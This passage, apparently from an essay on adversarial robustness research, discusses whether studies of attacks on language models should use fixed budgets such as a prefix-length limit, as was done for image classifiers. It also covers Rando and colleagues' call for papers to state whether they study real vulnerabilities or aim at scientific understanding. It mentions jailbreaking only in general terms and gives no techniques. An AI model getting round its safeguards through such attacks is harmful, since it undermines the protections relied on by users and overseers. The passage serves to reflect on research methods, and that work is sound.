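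A third objection is that the field only looks less successful because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could also set a budget for attacks on language models, such as a fixed prefix length, but have mostly chosen not to. Rando and colleagues want more of these well-defined problems, and ask researchers to state in each paper whether they are studying a real vulnerability or aiming for scientific understanding. The history of image classifiers supports both sides. A fixed budget let researchers trace the rise in robust accuracy over the years, but few real attackers have to keep to it. A limit on prefix length would make results just as comparable, but jailbreakers would have equally little reason to follow it.
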